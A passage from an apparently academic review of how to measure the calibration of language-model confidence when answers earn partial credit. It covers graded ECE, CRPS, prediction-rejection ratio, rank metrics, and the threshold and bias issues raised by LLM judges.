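Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, extend ECE and the Brier score to partial credit by putting the correctness score A in place of the label Y:

$$\mathrm{ECE}_{\text{graded}}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\bar A_m-\bar C_m\bigr|,\qquad \mathrm{SE}_{\text{graded}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(C_i-A_i)^2$$

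Here Ā_m is the mean correctness score in bin m and C̄_m is the mean confidence. If every score is 0 or 1, the formulas reduce to the ordinary ECE and Brier score.

The ten answers in the earlier example scored 0, 0, 0.2, 0.35, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.67, 1 and 1, an average of 0.472. A model that always states 70% confidence has a graded ECE of 0.228 and a graded squared error of 0.167. For a model that always states 50%, the figures are 0.028 and 0.116. With a threshold, which model had the lower ECE depended on τ. Graded scoring needs no threshold, and the 50% model has the lower error on both measures.

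### The average over all thresholds

Suppose that τ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. An answer with score A passes all thresholds up to A and fails the others, so its average label is A:

$$\int_0^1 \mathbf 1[A\ge\tau]\,d\tau=A$$

The answer's contribution to the Brier score is (1 − C)² when it passes and C² when it fails. The average over all thresholds is therefore

$$A(1-C)^2+(1-A)C^2=(C-A)^2+A(1-A)$$

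The first term on the right is the graded squared error. The second doesn't contain C, so on a fixed set of answers it adds the same amount for every confidence measure. In the ten-answer example, it averages 0.134. The 70% and 50% models have average Brier scores of 0.301 and 0.250, a difference of 0.051, and their graded squared errors differ by the same amount.

The second term does matter when two models give different answers. Suppose all of one model's answers score 0.5, while half of another's score 1 and half score 0, and both models always state 50% confidence. Both have an average Brier score of 0.25, but the graded squared error is 0 for the first model and 0.25 for the second.

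Graded ECE can be much lower than the average ECE across all thresholds, because overconfidence at strict thresholds cancels out underconfidence at lenient ones. The 50% model has a graded ECE of 0.028, but its ECE averages 0.218 over all thresholds. A model can therefore have a graded ECE close to zero and still have a large calibration error at most of the thresholds that researchers use.

### Rescaling the correctness score

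Continuous scoring gives every threshold equal weight on the scorer's own scale. A threshold of 0.05 counts as much as one of 0.5, and a different scale would change the weights. If v is an increasing function with v(0) = 0 and v(1) = 1, then

$$v(A)=\int_0^1 \mathbf 1[A\ge t]\,v'(t)\,dt$$

Replacing A with v(A) therefore gives each threshold t a weight of v′(t). If a scorer returned the squares of the original scores, the weight would be 2t, so a threshold of 0.8 would count four times as much as one of 0.2. With square roots, a threshold of 0.8 would count half as much as one of 0.2.

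In the ten-answer example, squaring each score lowers the mean from 0.47 to 0.34, so the graded ECEs of the 70% and 50% models become 0.36 and 0.16. Taking the square root of each score instead raises the mean to 0.60 and gives both models a graded ECE of about 0.10. Neither change affects the order of the answers.

*Weighted scoringRules* (2023) uses this equivalence to emphasise particular outcomes when evaluating forecasts. A single correctness threshold is the extreme case, in which v jumps from 0 to 1 at τ. A researcher who considers only thresholds from 0.3 to 0.7 defensible could instead set scores below 0.3 to 0 and scores above 0.7 to 1, and rescale the scores in between linearly from 0 to 1.

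### Probability and degree

The main objection to graded calibration is that confidence and similarity are different quantities. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models*, point out that a single confidence value for a long answer is ambiguous. A value of 70% could mean a 70% chance that the answer is completely correct, or certainty that it is 70% correct. (This is a different team from the one that proposed rank-calibration.)

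On quiz questions, treating confidence as a degree of correctness can make a useless confidence measure look perfect. The right answer "A soccer match" and the wrong answer "B and F" both have a ROUGE-L score of 2/3. Suppose half of a model's answers are like the first and half like the second. A measure that gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one has a graded squared error of 0.28 and a graded ECE of 0.5. A measure that always gives 2/3 has no error on either metric, although it can't separate right answers from wrong ones.

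Graded ECE equals the true ECE if, in each confidence bin, the average correctness score equals the share of right answers. This is plausible when nearly all scores are 0 or 1 and the scorer makes few mistakes. It fails for partial matches. In Chen and colleagues' hand-labelled sample, only about 26% of the TriviaQA answers that scored between 0.6 and 0.7 were right, but graded scoring would count each as 0.6 to 0.7 of a right answer.

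The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), used in weather forecasting, distinguishes the two meanings. It evaluates a forecast that gives a probability for every possible outcome. As *Evaluating forecasts for high-impact events using transformed kernel scores* (2022) explains, the CRPS is the Brier score integrated over all thresholds, a result that dates from 1976. Using a single confidence value C at every threshold is equivalent to forecasting a correctness score of 1 with probability C and 0 with probability 1 − C. The average Brier score derived above is the CRPS of this forecast.

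The table compares the two meanings of "0.7". Lower values are better.

| Correctness score | Graded squared error | CRPS, 70% chance of scoring 1, otherwise 0 | CRPS, certain to score 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.30 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.21 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.70 |

If the answer scores 0.7, the graded squared error is 0 regardless of what the model's confidence meant, but the CRPS is 0 only if the model predicted a partly correct answer.

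### Predicting the expected degree

One reply to the objection is to ask the model to predict the same quantity that the scorer measures. Yang and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-72B, two open models from 2024, on 500 examples from each of two datasets. In IF-multi, each prompt sets three to five requirements that a program can check, and the correctness score is the share that the response meets. In APPS, the model writes a program, and the score is the share of official test cases it passes. Each model predicted this share for its own response, so a confidence of 0.7 and a score of 0.7 both refer to meeting 70% of the requirements or passing 70% of the test cases.

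The larger model scored higher on both datasets (0.551 against 0.441 on IF-multi, and 0.532 against 0.317 on APPS) and had lower calibration errors. Yang and colleagues then tested whether its calibration errors were lower because its answers were better. They compared the models using only examples on which both had the same score, and separately after reweighting the larger model's examples to match the smaller model's distribution of scores. The table shows the larger model's error minus the smaller model's, so negative values favour the larger model.

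| Dataset and metric | All examples | Equal scores only | Reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| IF-multi, graded squared error | −0.060 | +0.014 | +0.015 |
| IF-multi, graded ECE | −0.058 | +0.032 | +0.031 |
| APPS, graded squared error | −0.063 | +0.067 | +0.098 |
| APPS, graded ECE | −0.080 | +0.059 | +0.085 |

The smaller model does better in all eight adjusted comparisons. Yang and colleagues conclude that differences in accuracy distort comparisons of calibration even when answers receive partial credit.

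But the adjustment can itself create a reversal. Suppose one model always predicts 0.8 and scores 0.8 on average, while another always predicts 0.4 and scores 0.4. Both have a graded ECE of 0. Reweighting the first model's examples to an average score of 0.4 raises its graded ECE to 0.4, even though it was calibrated on the original examples. The results show that the larger model's advantage depends on its better scores, but not that the smaller model is better calibrated.

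Researchers can also predict an answer's expected degree of correctness without asking the model to estimate it. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) uses a set of scored answers to convert uncertainty values into expected correctness scores. One version takes the average score in each uncertainty bin, which can change the order of the answers. Another fits a curve that never rises as uncertainty increases, which keeps the order. The paper evaluates the converted values by their squared difference from the correctness score. The converted confidence predicts the scorer's output, so a value of 0.7 based on ROUGE-L means an expected ROUGE-L score of 0.7.

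### A distribution over degrees

An expected correctness of 0.5 could describe an answer that is certainly half right, or one that is equally likely to be completely right or completely wrong. Huang, Liu and colleagues therefore represent confidence as a set of probabilities, one for each level of correctness. In one of their methods, the model repeatedly grades its own answer from 0 to 5, and the share of grades at each level becomes the probability of that level. Another method samples more answers and uses the distribution of their similarities to the main answer.

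They measure calibration separately at each level and weight the results by how often the level occurs. If q_s is the probability that the model gives to level s, their metric is

$$\mathrm{ECE\text{-}M}=\sum_s \Pr(A=s)\;\mathbb E\,\bigl|\Pr(A=s\mid q_s)-q_s\bigr|$$

The experiments used three datasets of questions that need long answers or lists (ASQA, QAMPARI and ELI5) and one news summarization dataset (CNN/DailyMail). The five models were Llama-2-13b, Llama-2-70b, Vicuna-13b, Llama-3-8b and GPT-3.5-turbo, all from 2023 or 2024.

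Comparing two of the methods shows the effect of keeping the whole distribution. Both measure the word overlap between the main answer and each sampled answer. One averages the overlaps into a single value and treats that value as certain, while the other keeps them as a distribution. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Dataset | ECE-M, single value | ECE-M, distribution | Correlation with correctness, both methods |
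|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 0.359 | 0.288 | 0.271 |
| QAMPARI | 0.460 | 0.384 | 0.386 |
| ELI5 | 0.384 | 0.271 | 0.167 |
| CNN/DailyMail | 0.632 | 0.571 | 0.088 |

Keeping the distribution lowers ECE-M on all four datasets. The correlation is the same for both methods because it uses only the expected value.

However, a serious weakness of ECE-M is that it can give a respectable score to a method whose confidence is almost unrelated to correctness. Sequence likelihood is so small for long answers that it puts nearly all the probability on the lowest level. On ASQA, sequence likelihood had a correlation with correctness of only 0.007, yet its ECE-M of 0.282 was slightly better than that of the distribution of overlaps. This can happen because a method that gives no probability to a rare level has only a small error at that level.

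Huang, Liu and colleagues note that ECE-M also ignores the distance between levels, so they report correlation as well. The CRPS accounts for distance. If an answer scores 1, a forecast that puts all its probability on 0.8 has a CRPS of 0.2, and a forecast that puts all its probability on 0 has a CRPS of 1.

Some distributions of confidence do not describe degrees of correctness. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies phrases such as "I believe" and "probably", which different readers take to mean different probabilities. The distribution of these probabilities shows how much readers agree about the stated chance that an answer is right, but the answer itself is still either right or wrong.

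### The prediction-rejection ratio

If confidence is only used to decide which answers to discard, its values don't need to match a degree of correctness. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues therefore use the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) as the main metric for whole answers in their LM-Polygraph benchmark. They criticise AUROC because it requires a quality threshold, which researchers have chosen arbitrarily, and rank correlation because it gives little indication of a confidence measure's practical benefit.

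PRR compares the area under the curve of average correctness scores with the areas for random rejection and for an ideal order, which rejects the lowest-scoring answers first:

$$\mathrm{PRR}=\frac{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{measure}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ideal}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{random}}}$$

According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026), a PRR of 0.5 means that the measure achieves half of the possible reduction in error. Agnimo and colleagues point out that a measure worse than random rejection has a negative PRR, although some papers give the range as 0 to 1.

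The earlier example had four answers, with scores of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. Measure X swapped the middle two, and measure Y swapped the top two. The table shows the average score of the remaining answers.

| Answers kept | X | Y | Ideal order | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

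Over all four rows, PRR is 0.90 for X and 0.59 for Y. But *ReDAct* (2026) computes PRR only up to 50% rejection, because discarding more answers can artificially inflate quality. Over only the first three rows, PRR is 0.79 for X and 1 for Y. Using PRR means choosing a maximum rejection rate instead of a correctness threshold, and this choice can also reverse a ranking. A developer who could never discard more than a third of the answers should set that maximum accordingly.

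PRR also depends on the scale of the correctness scores. Each average score in the table is the accuracy averaged over all thresholds, so PRR over the full range of rejection rates is a weighted average of the PRRs at each threshold. In a large dataset, if a fraction a of the answers pass a threshold, its weight is proportional to −a ln a, which is largest when about 37% pass. Rescaling the scores changes how much of the scale the thresholds with the most weight occupy.

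A paper that reports PRR may still have used a correctness threshold. *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* describes PRR as the precision of the remaining answers, and precision requires binary labels.

The choice of scorer also matters. Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues found that conditional pointwise mutual information was by far the best measure on summaries when correctness was scored with ROUGE-L. With AlignScore, over all tasks and two small open models, its PRR was below zero for most output lengths.

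In the same results, the PRR of sequence likelihood fell from 0.71 for outputs of one or two characters to 0.26 for those longer than 210 characters. The PRR of the degree measure, which is based on agreement among samples, stayed almost the same (0.64 and 0.63). The shortest outputs probably came mainly from multiple-choice questions, so the type of task may explain part of the decline.

### Rank correlation and the coefficient of predictive ability

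Rank correlation measures how closely the order of answers by confidence matches their order by correctness score. Spearman's coefficient uses the difference d_i between an answer's two ranks. With n answers and no ties, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The coefficient is 1 for identical orders, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. X and Y each have two answers that are one place out of order, so ρ is 0.8 for both.

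In *Improving the Calibration of Confidence Scores in Text Generation*, Flores, Ernst and Cheung (2025) used Spearman's coefficient to compare confidence measures on BART and Flan-T5, two older models they trained for each task. They scored question answering with word-level F1, translation with BLEU and summaries with ROUGE-L. Their new measure is high when a few candidate answers hold most of the probability. With Flan-T5 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts, its coefficient was 0.45, while the best existing measure's was 0.37.

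The published correlations are absolute values, so readers can't tell whether any measure ranked the answers backwards. Flores and colleagues also call this correlation calibration, although it can't detect overconfidence. They acknowledge that continuous outcomes still need a metric that compares confidence with quality as ECE compares it with accuracy.

Ties make Spearman's coefficient harder to interpret. Ielanskyi and colleagues describe it as equivalent to AUROC when the correctness labels are binary. This is true for the order of confidence measures on one set of labels, but the values differ. For a large dataset with a share a of right answers and no ties in confidence,

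$$\rho=\sqrt{12\,a(1-a)}\,\Bigl(\mathrm{AUROC}-\tfrac12\Bigr)$$

A perfect confidence measure has a ρ of 0.87 if half the answers are right, but only 0.52 if 90% are right. On datasets such as TriviaQA, where most scores are near 0 or 1, a low correlation may partly reflect the model's accuracy.

Gneiting and Walz's coefficient of predictive ability (CPA) avoids this problem. It equals AUROC for binary labels, and a perfect measure always scores 1. For graded answers, it is a weighted average of the AUROCs at every threshold that divides the answers differently. Each threshold's weight is proportional to n₋n₊, the number of pairs it separates, where n₋ is the number of answers below the threshold and n₊ is the number that reach it.

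For the four answers, the three thresholds have weights of 3, 4 and 3. X's AUROCs are 1, 0.75 and 1, so its CPA is (3 + 3 + 3)/10 = 0.9. Y's are 1, 1 and 0.67, so its CPA is also 0.9. If there are no ties, CPA equals (ρ + 1)/2, and so does CMA, the later measure that Walz and colleagues used on the rank-calibration data.

CPA also depends less than the C index on how finely a scorer grades. Gneiting and Walz simulated normally distributed outcomes and a predictor with a correlation of 0.8. When they split the outcomes into two equal halves, both indices equaled the AUROC of 0.88. With continuous outcomes, CPA was 0.89 but the C index fell to 0.80. A C index from a two-level scorer is therefore not comparable with one from a hundred-level scorer.

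CPA, like Spearman's coefficient, doesn't change if a scorer is rescaled without changing the order of the answers, so it can't detect miscalibration. The table shows two models that fail in opposite ways on the four answers. One orders the answers correctly but states confidences of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and the other always states 0.5.

| Metric | Correct order, overconfident | Always 0.5 |
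|---|---|---|
| Graded ECE, one bin | 0.375 | 0 |
| Graded squared error | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| PRR | 1 | 0 |
| Spearman's coefficient | 1 | undefined |
| CPA | 1 | 0.5 |

The ranking metrics don't reflect the first model's overconfidence, and graded ECE doesn't reflect the second model's failure to distinguish the answers. Graded squared error reflects both failures but combines them in one number, and here it gives a better score to the model whose confidence carries no information.

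### When a cut-off is appropriate

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that existing calibration metrics already work for tasks where correctness is binary or can be made binary with a standard threshold, such as multiple choice, short answers, maths and code. They are concerned that developers don't report calibration at all. They checked the public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results in any. They accept that open-ended generation still lacks agreed definitions of confidence and correctness, but they don't want developers to wait for those definitions before reporting calibration on simpler tasks.

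Their argument is convincing for multiple choice and for maths problems with a single final answer, where partial credit would add nothing. Short factual answers are also usually either right or wrong, but a similarity score is imperfect evidence of which. Neither a threshold nor graded scoring corrects the score of "B and F", so better labels would help more than a different metric. The case for graded scoring is strongest where quality itself varies by degree, as with paper titles or long explanations.

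For code, the share of tests passed is useful for comparing two models' partial progress, but a program that fails one test in ten may be useless to someone who needs to run it. That person needs the probability that all the tests pass, which means setting the correctness threshold at 1.

A cut-off is also necessary when software has to choose between two actions. Huang, Liu and colleagues describe a system in which Llama-2-13b answers a question first. The system keeps that answer only if the probability that it reaches a required correctness score, τ_s, is higher than a second cut-off, τ_c. Otherwise, GPT-4 takes over. With a distribution over degrees of correctness, a developer can change τ_s later without measuring confidence again.

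They evaluate such decisions with selective F1, which combines the share of accepted answers that reach τ_s with the share of answers reaching τ_s that the system accepts. They set τ_s just above the best model's average score, at 0.4 for QAMPARI and 0.8 for the other datasets, so the threshold depends on the models being compared, not on what a user needs. Selective F1 also rewards good answers, not only reliable confidence. On ASQA, GPT-3.5-turbo had the highest selective F1 of the five models (0.767), even though it also had the highest ECE-M and the lowest correlation.

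If the exact requirement is uncertain, a researcher can average over a range of plausible cut-offs. *Evaluating Extreme Precipitation Forecasts* (2025) does this for heavy rain by giving full weight to every threshold above a chosen level and none to the rest. It evaluates forecasts on all days, including dry ones, because testing only the days with heavy rain would favour a forecaster who always predicts it. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) goes further and also scores forecasts by the profit from the decisions they lead to. For question answering, a researcher could similarly weight thresholds by the harm of accepting an answer of each quality, but someone would have to estimate that harm.

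## Does grading by a language model remove the threshold problem?

An LLM judge removes the numerical threshold only if it labels each answer right or wrong, and then the wording of its prompt determines how complete an answer must be to count as right. A judge that returns a grade still needs a threshold. On short factual questions, the threshold often matters less than it does for ROUGE-L, because judges give few answers intermediate grades. The judge's mistakes can matter more than the threshold, especially if they depend on the same things as the model's confidence.

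### Judges that return a grade

*UQLM* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026), a Python package for measuring confidence, offers four formats for a judge's output: correct or incorrect; correct, incorrect or uncertain, with uncertain scored as 0.5; any number from 0 to 1; and a five-point scale from 0 to 1. Every format except the first can return a score between right and wrong, so a researcher who needs binary labels must choose a threshold.

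The prompt that Lin and colleagues introduced in 2023 is still in use. The judge rates from 0 to 100 how consistent an answer is with the reference answer, and answers rated above 70 count as correct. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the prompt with GPT-4o-mini, and *SENECA* (2026) uses it with Granite-4.0-H-Small, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Both papers add one worked example, about the capital of France, with a rating of 100, but the prompt doesn't describe an answer that would be rated 70.

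The 2025 paper dropped ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.3 partly because the right threshold may vary with the model and dataset. The same objection applies to language-model judges. *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models* (2026) had judges rate how well each step of a predicted clinical pathway matched a reference step, and fitted a threshold for each judge to human labels. The fitted threshold was 0.7 for GPT-5.4 Mini and 0.9 for Qwen3-8B, although the prompt spelled out the scoring criteria.

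Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, had Llama 3 70B grade answers in steps of 0.1 and counted scores above 0.5 as correct. Their prompt defines 0.0 as totally wrong and 1.0 as totally right but doesn't describe the scores in between. For summaries and translations, they raised the threshold to 0.9. If scores must also exceed this threshold, rather than just meet it, only 1.0 passes. With the threshold at 0.9, the five models they tested were graded correct on 12% to 48% of summaries and 91% to 97% of translations. The low figures for summaries may reflect the threshold as much as the models' performance.

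### Ratings near the extremes

As with similarity scores, the threshold hardly affects ECE when nearly every answer scores 0 or 1.

Hamidieh and colleagues provide indirect evidence that LLM judges mostly give scores of 0 or 1. They compared the scores that Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o gave to 100 answers on an 11-step scale. The scores were identical for 93 answers, and for another 5 they differed but fell on the same side of 0.5. Such close agreement is easiest to explain if most scores were 0 or 1, but the comparison doesn't show the scores themselves.

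*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) provides more direct evidence. Its grader, FactForm, has a language model fill in a short form about each answer, which a program converts into a score from 0 to 1. About 94% of answers scored exactly 0 or 1 before any deduction for errors. Based on the published shares, moving a threshold from 0.35 to 0.65 would relabel fewer than 1% of answers in a single run.

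Feng and colleagues also tested three ordinary judges that saw only the reference answers. One gave a verdict, one chose among five levels and one gave any score from 0 to 1. Their balanced errors, which average the mean error on right answers and the mean error on wrong ones, were almost the same (0.112, 0.116 and 0.116), but the mix of errors differed. The verdict judge had a mean error of 0.198 on right answers and 0.027 on wrong ones, while the five-level judge had 0.161 and 0.071. Asking for a verdict had much the same effect as setting a fairly high threshold.

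Scores can also bunch at one end. In *Play Favorites* (2025), where judges rated the general quality of other models' outputs, most average scores lay between 0.90 and 1.0. If individual ratings bunch like that, a threshold of 0.7 passes nearly every answer, while one of 0.95 falls in the middle of the cluster.

### The standard inside a yes-or-no prompt

Ielanskyi and colleagues used two yes-or-no prompts that differ by a few words. With one, the grading model judges whether the proposed answer means the same as the reference answer. With the other, it judges whether the proposed answer is correct, given the reference answer as an example. If the reference answer is "half a loaf", the proposed answer "A bad excuse" fails the first test but could pass the second.

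Some prompts contain a numerical threshold. *Scaling Generalist Data-Analytic Agents* (2025) has a judge return 0 or 1 and accept any number within 3% of the reference. The instruction is faulty because the judge is asked to compare 3% with the ratio of the predicted answer to the true one, which is 1 rather than 0 for an exact answer. The worked example in the prompt uses the relative error instead, so the judge probably applies the intended rule.

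The rules for partial, hedged and wordy answers vary more. The table compares two prompts from Feng and colleagues with a five-point rubric for truthfulness from *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026).

| Prompt | Partly right | Hedged or missing answer | Extra detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict judge | incorrect | a refusal is incorrect | affects the verdict |
| FactForm | 0.6 if the evidence doesn't settle it | doubt followed by an answer counts as that answer; a refusal gets 0 | errors count only if they concern what the question asks |
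| Truthfulness rubric | 3 out of 5 for mixed claims | no penalty for hedging; declining to repeat a misconception scores high | length has no effect |

Under the verdict prompt, "A drummer" should fail against the reference "a drummer and drum", whereas FactForm could give it 0.6. The rule for hedging matters most for research on confidence. A model probably hedges more when it is unsure, so if a judge rejects correct but hedged answers, any measure that gives those answers low confidence will score better.

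### A choice that changed with the labels

Feng and colleagues tested whether grading errors can lead a developer to pick the wrong confidence measure. Their pilot used 300 questions, 100 each from NQ-Open, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and a compressed version of Qwen3-8B each answered every question and then gave a probability that the answer was right.

The candidates were this raw stated confidence, versions of it recalibrated with Platt scaling or isotonic regression, and a constant. For Qwen, there were also candidates based on token probabilities. For each model and dataset, the researchers fitted the recalibrations on 107 questions and chose the candidate with the lowest Brier score on another 48, using only exact-match labels for both steps. They held out 90 questions for the test and had already used the other 55 for development.

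Under exact matching, a recalibrated measure did best in four of the six combinations and the constant did best in the other two. Two people labelled the 180 test answers only after this comparison, and a third settled disagreements. They judged 141 answers right or wrong, and 37 of the remaining 39 were refusals to answer. The researchers later repeated the procedure on 255 new questions, choosing one measure for all six combinations.

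The table gives the Brier score of the chosen measures minus that of raw confidence, so a negative number means the chosen measures did better. 95% intervals are in brackets.

| Labels | Pilot, 141 answers | New questions, 144 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | −0.239 | −0.121 |
| Human | +0.103 (0.033 to 0.166) | +0.017 (−0.031 to 0.060) |
| Human, refusals count as wrong | +0.134 (0.071 to 0.192) | +0.051 (0.010 to 0.089) |

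In the pilot, the measures that looked much better than raw confidence were actually worse. Exact matching rejected 48 of the 115 right answers and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones, so it put accuracy at 48%, while human grading put it at 82%. Recalibrating to labels like these lowers confidence too much. A system that accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence would accept 57 fewer right answers per 100 with the chosen measures than with raw confidence, and only 8 fewer wrong ones.

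The result on new questions is much weaker. Its interval includes zero unless refusals count as wrong, so the strength of the conclusion depends on a grading rule that many papers don't state.

An exact formula shows how each mislabelled answer contributes. Let p and q be the values that two confidence measures give an answer, Y its true label and s the score from the grader. Switching from the true label to the grader's score changes the difference between the measures' squared errors by

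$$\bigl[(p-s)^2-(q-s)^2\bigr]-\bigl[(p-Y)^2-(q-Y)^2\bigr]=-2\,(p-q)(s-Y)$$

One correct answer in the pilot had a raw confidence of 1.00 and a recalibrated confidence of 0.72. With the true label, the recalibrated value has the larger squared error, by 0.08. Exact matching marked the answer wrong, and with that label the recalibrated value has the smaller squared error, by 0.48. The grading error therefore shifts the difference in squared error by 0.56, which matches the formula. A grading error doesn't affect this difference when the two confidence values are equal.

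Grading by LLM judges corrected the choice between raw confidence and isotonic regression only some of the time. On the pilot answers, grades from all three judges that saw only the references favoured raw confidence, as human grades did. On the new questions, grades from all three favoured isotonic regression, as exact matching did, although that choice worsened the Brier score by only 0.017.

### Giving the judge more than the reference

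Feng and colleagues blame incomplete and outdated references for many of the remaining errors. In one example, the question asks for the largest city in Ohio and the reference is Cleveland. The answer "Columbus" is now right, but a judge that relies on the reference rejects it. On 26 answers that were wrong according to the references but that people accepted, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that also received retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

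FactForm accepts an answer that matches a reference, unless the answer contains an error about the thing asked. For other answers, the judge consults a short note that a language model has compiled from Wikipedia using the question alone, so the answer can't influence which facts the note contains. If the note doesn't settle whether the answer is right and the answer differs from every reference, the judge uses its own knowledge. A fixed table converts the completed form into a score, and the judge's estimated probability that the answer is right contributes 10% of the total.

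The main test used 998 answers from EVOUNA, which collects five older systems' answers to NQ and TriviaQA questions. People labelled 400 of them. FactForm had a balanced error of 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best of eight other graders. Its scores also separated right from wrong answers better, with an AUROC of 0.985 versus 0.930.

FactForm's improvement came from answers labelled incorrect in EVOUNA, about 30% of which were factually correct. On answers labelled correct, the verdict judge was more accurate, with a balanced error of 0.192 compared with FactForm's 0.244. The comparison's design also somewhat favours FactForm, because the annotators judged factual correctness while the competing judges were instructed to use only the references.

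FactForm's advantage also depends on the judge model. When GPT-6.1 Terra replaced DeepSeek, FactForm's balanced error on answers that every grader scored was 0.071, compared with about 0.050 for the ordinary judges, though the difference could be due to chance. There is also no firm evidence that FactForm leads to better choices of confidence measure. On the pilot and the new questions, it led to the same choices as human grading, but the researchers had developed it on those answers. On the EVOUNA answers, it narrowly missed the best measure, as did most of the other graders.

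### Averaging over several judges

Ielanskyi and colleagues propose using many judges instead of looking for one good one. They calculate a confidence measure's AUROC separately with each judge's labels and average the results:

$$\overline{\mathrm{AUROC}}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathrm{AUROC}_k$$

The K judges differed in model, prompt and temperature. The pool included Llama 3 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, two Qwen2.5 models and DeepSeek-V3, and used the two yes-or-no prompts and temperatures of 0.5 and 1. The judging cost about $40 in total.

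With a single judge, the standard deviation of a measure's AUROC reached 0.04, so two studies using different judges could easily get results several points apart. Averaging four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about ten reduced it little further. The halving follows from the method, because the researchers drew judges at random, with replacement, from 14 sets of results, and the average of four independent draws always has half the standard deviation of one. The experiment measures how much the available judges disagree, but not how far their average is from the truth.

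Errors that the judges share don't average out. For example, if any two judges' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four judges lowers the standard deviation of the error by only 21%, and no number of judges can lower it by more than 29%. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which the larger and more accurate ones made highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. It also cites evidence that juries of smaller judges from different companies can reduce bias. But averaging can't get "Columbus" marked correct if every judge must follow the outdated reference.

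Ielanskyi and colleagues also tested judges on COLLIE, where a model writes text under constraints that a program can check exactly. Only the largest judges, given the prompt that asks whether the answer is correct, ranked the confidence measures even roughly as the program did. A valid text can differ completely from the reference text, so asking whether the two mean the same doesn't test whether the answer is correct. The researchers recommend comparing confidence measures on tasks with exact checks, such as code and constrained writing.

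### When the same model grades and supplies the confidence

A model that grades its own answers can repeat the mistakes it made when answering. Suppose a model is right on 60 of 100 questions. It has high confidence in all 60 right answers and in 10 of the 40 wrong ones, and low confidence in the other 30. The true AUROC is 0.88. If the same model grades the answers and accepts the 10 errors it is confident about, the measured AUROC rises to 1. If an unrelated judge instead accepts 10 wrong answers at random, the measured AUROC falls to about 0.82, even though both judges are 90% accurate.

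The reference answer limits this risk, since a judge given the reference "Bruce" is unlikely to accept "Orca". The risk is greater when the reference is vague or the judge is allowed to use its own knowledge. FactForm relied on the judge's knowledge for about 13% of the labelled EVOUNA answers. Other systems wrote those answers. In the pilot, however, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash wrote half of the answers, stated its confidence in them and later graded them for FactForm.

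Bouchard and colleagues' package can combine several confidence measures, including the model's own judgement of its answer, and tune the weight of each on questions with known answers. Unless the user supplies a grading function, the model that wrote the answers also grades them against the answer key. The tuning could then give too much weight to the model's judgement of its own answers.

However, a high score under self-grading doesn't prove bias. *Play Favorites* points out that when a judge rates its own outputs above those of other models, the outputs may really be better, and only a separate measure of quality, such as human scores, can show whether they are. To test for this bias in confidence evaluation, researchers could grade the same answers with the model itself, with an unrelated model and by hand, then check whether self-grading raises the AUROC of self-assessment more than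 that of other confidence measures.

### Correctness in the semantic-sampling framework

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, avoid a numerical threshold by grouping answers by meaning. They draw 50 answers to each question from the model being tested, and GPT-5.4 does the grouping. The most common meaning becomes the tested model's answer, and its share of the 50 answers is the confidence. Each group is either correct or incorrect relative to the reference answer.

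The framework has two versions. One uses the same 50 answers to identify the most common meaning and to measure its share, which tends to overstate confidence. The other uses 25 answers to identify the most common meaning and the remaining 25 to measure its share. The researchers tested five commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on three sets of questions. The split version had a lower ECE than both the unsplit version and verbalised confidence in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and question set.

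The paper doesn't name the grader that compares answers with the reference or give the grading prompt, so readers can't tell how partial answers were graded. Their treatment affects the size of the reported errors. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 had an average confidence of 0.835 in the unsplit version and an accuracy of 0.482, and its ECE of 0.353 equals the difference. If a more lenient grader accepted another 5% of all answers, ECE could fall by 0.05. Splitting the sample lowered it by only 0.007. The comparison between the two versions is less sensitive to the choice of grader than the ECE itself, because both versions use the same labels and a different grader would usually move both errors together.

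Grouping the answers also requires a standard. The tested model's measured confidence is higher if GPT-5.4 puts "Tommy" and "Little Tommy Stout" in the same group than if it separates them. GPT-5.4 is also one of the five models under test, so any tendency to group its own answers differently from the other models' would affect its measured confidence.

### The cost of checking a judge

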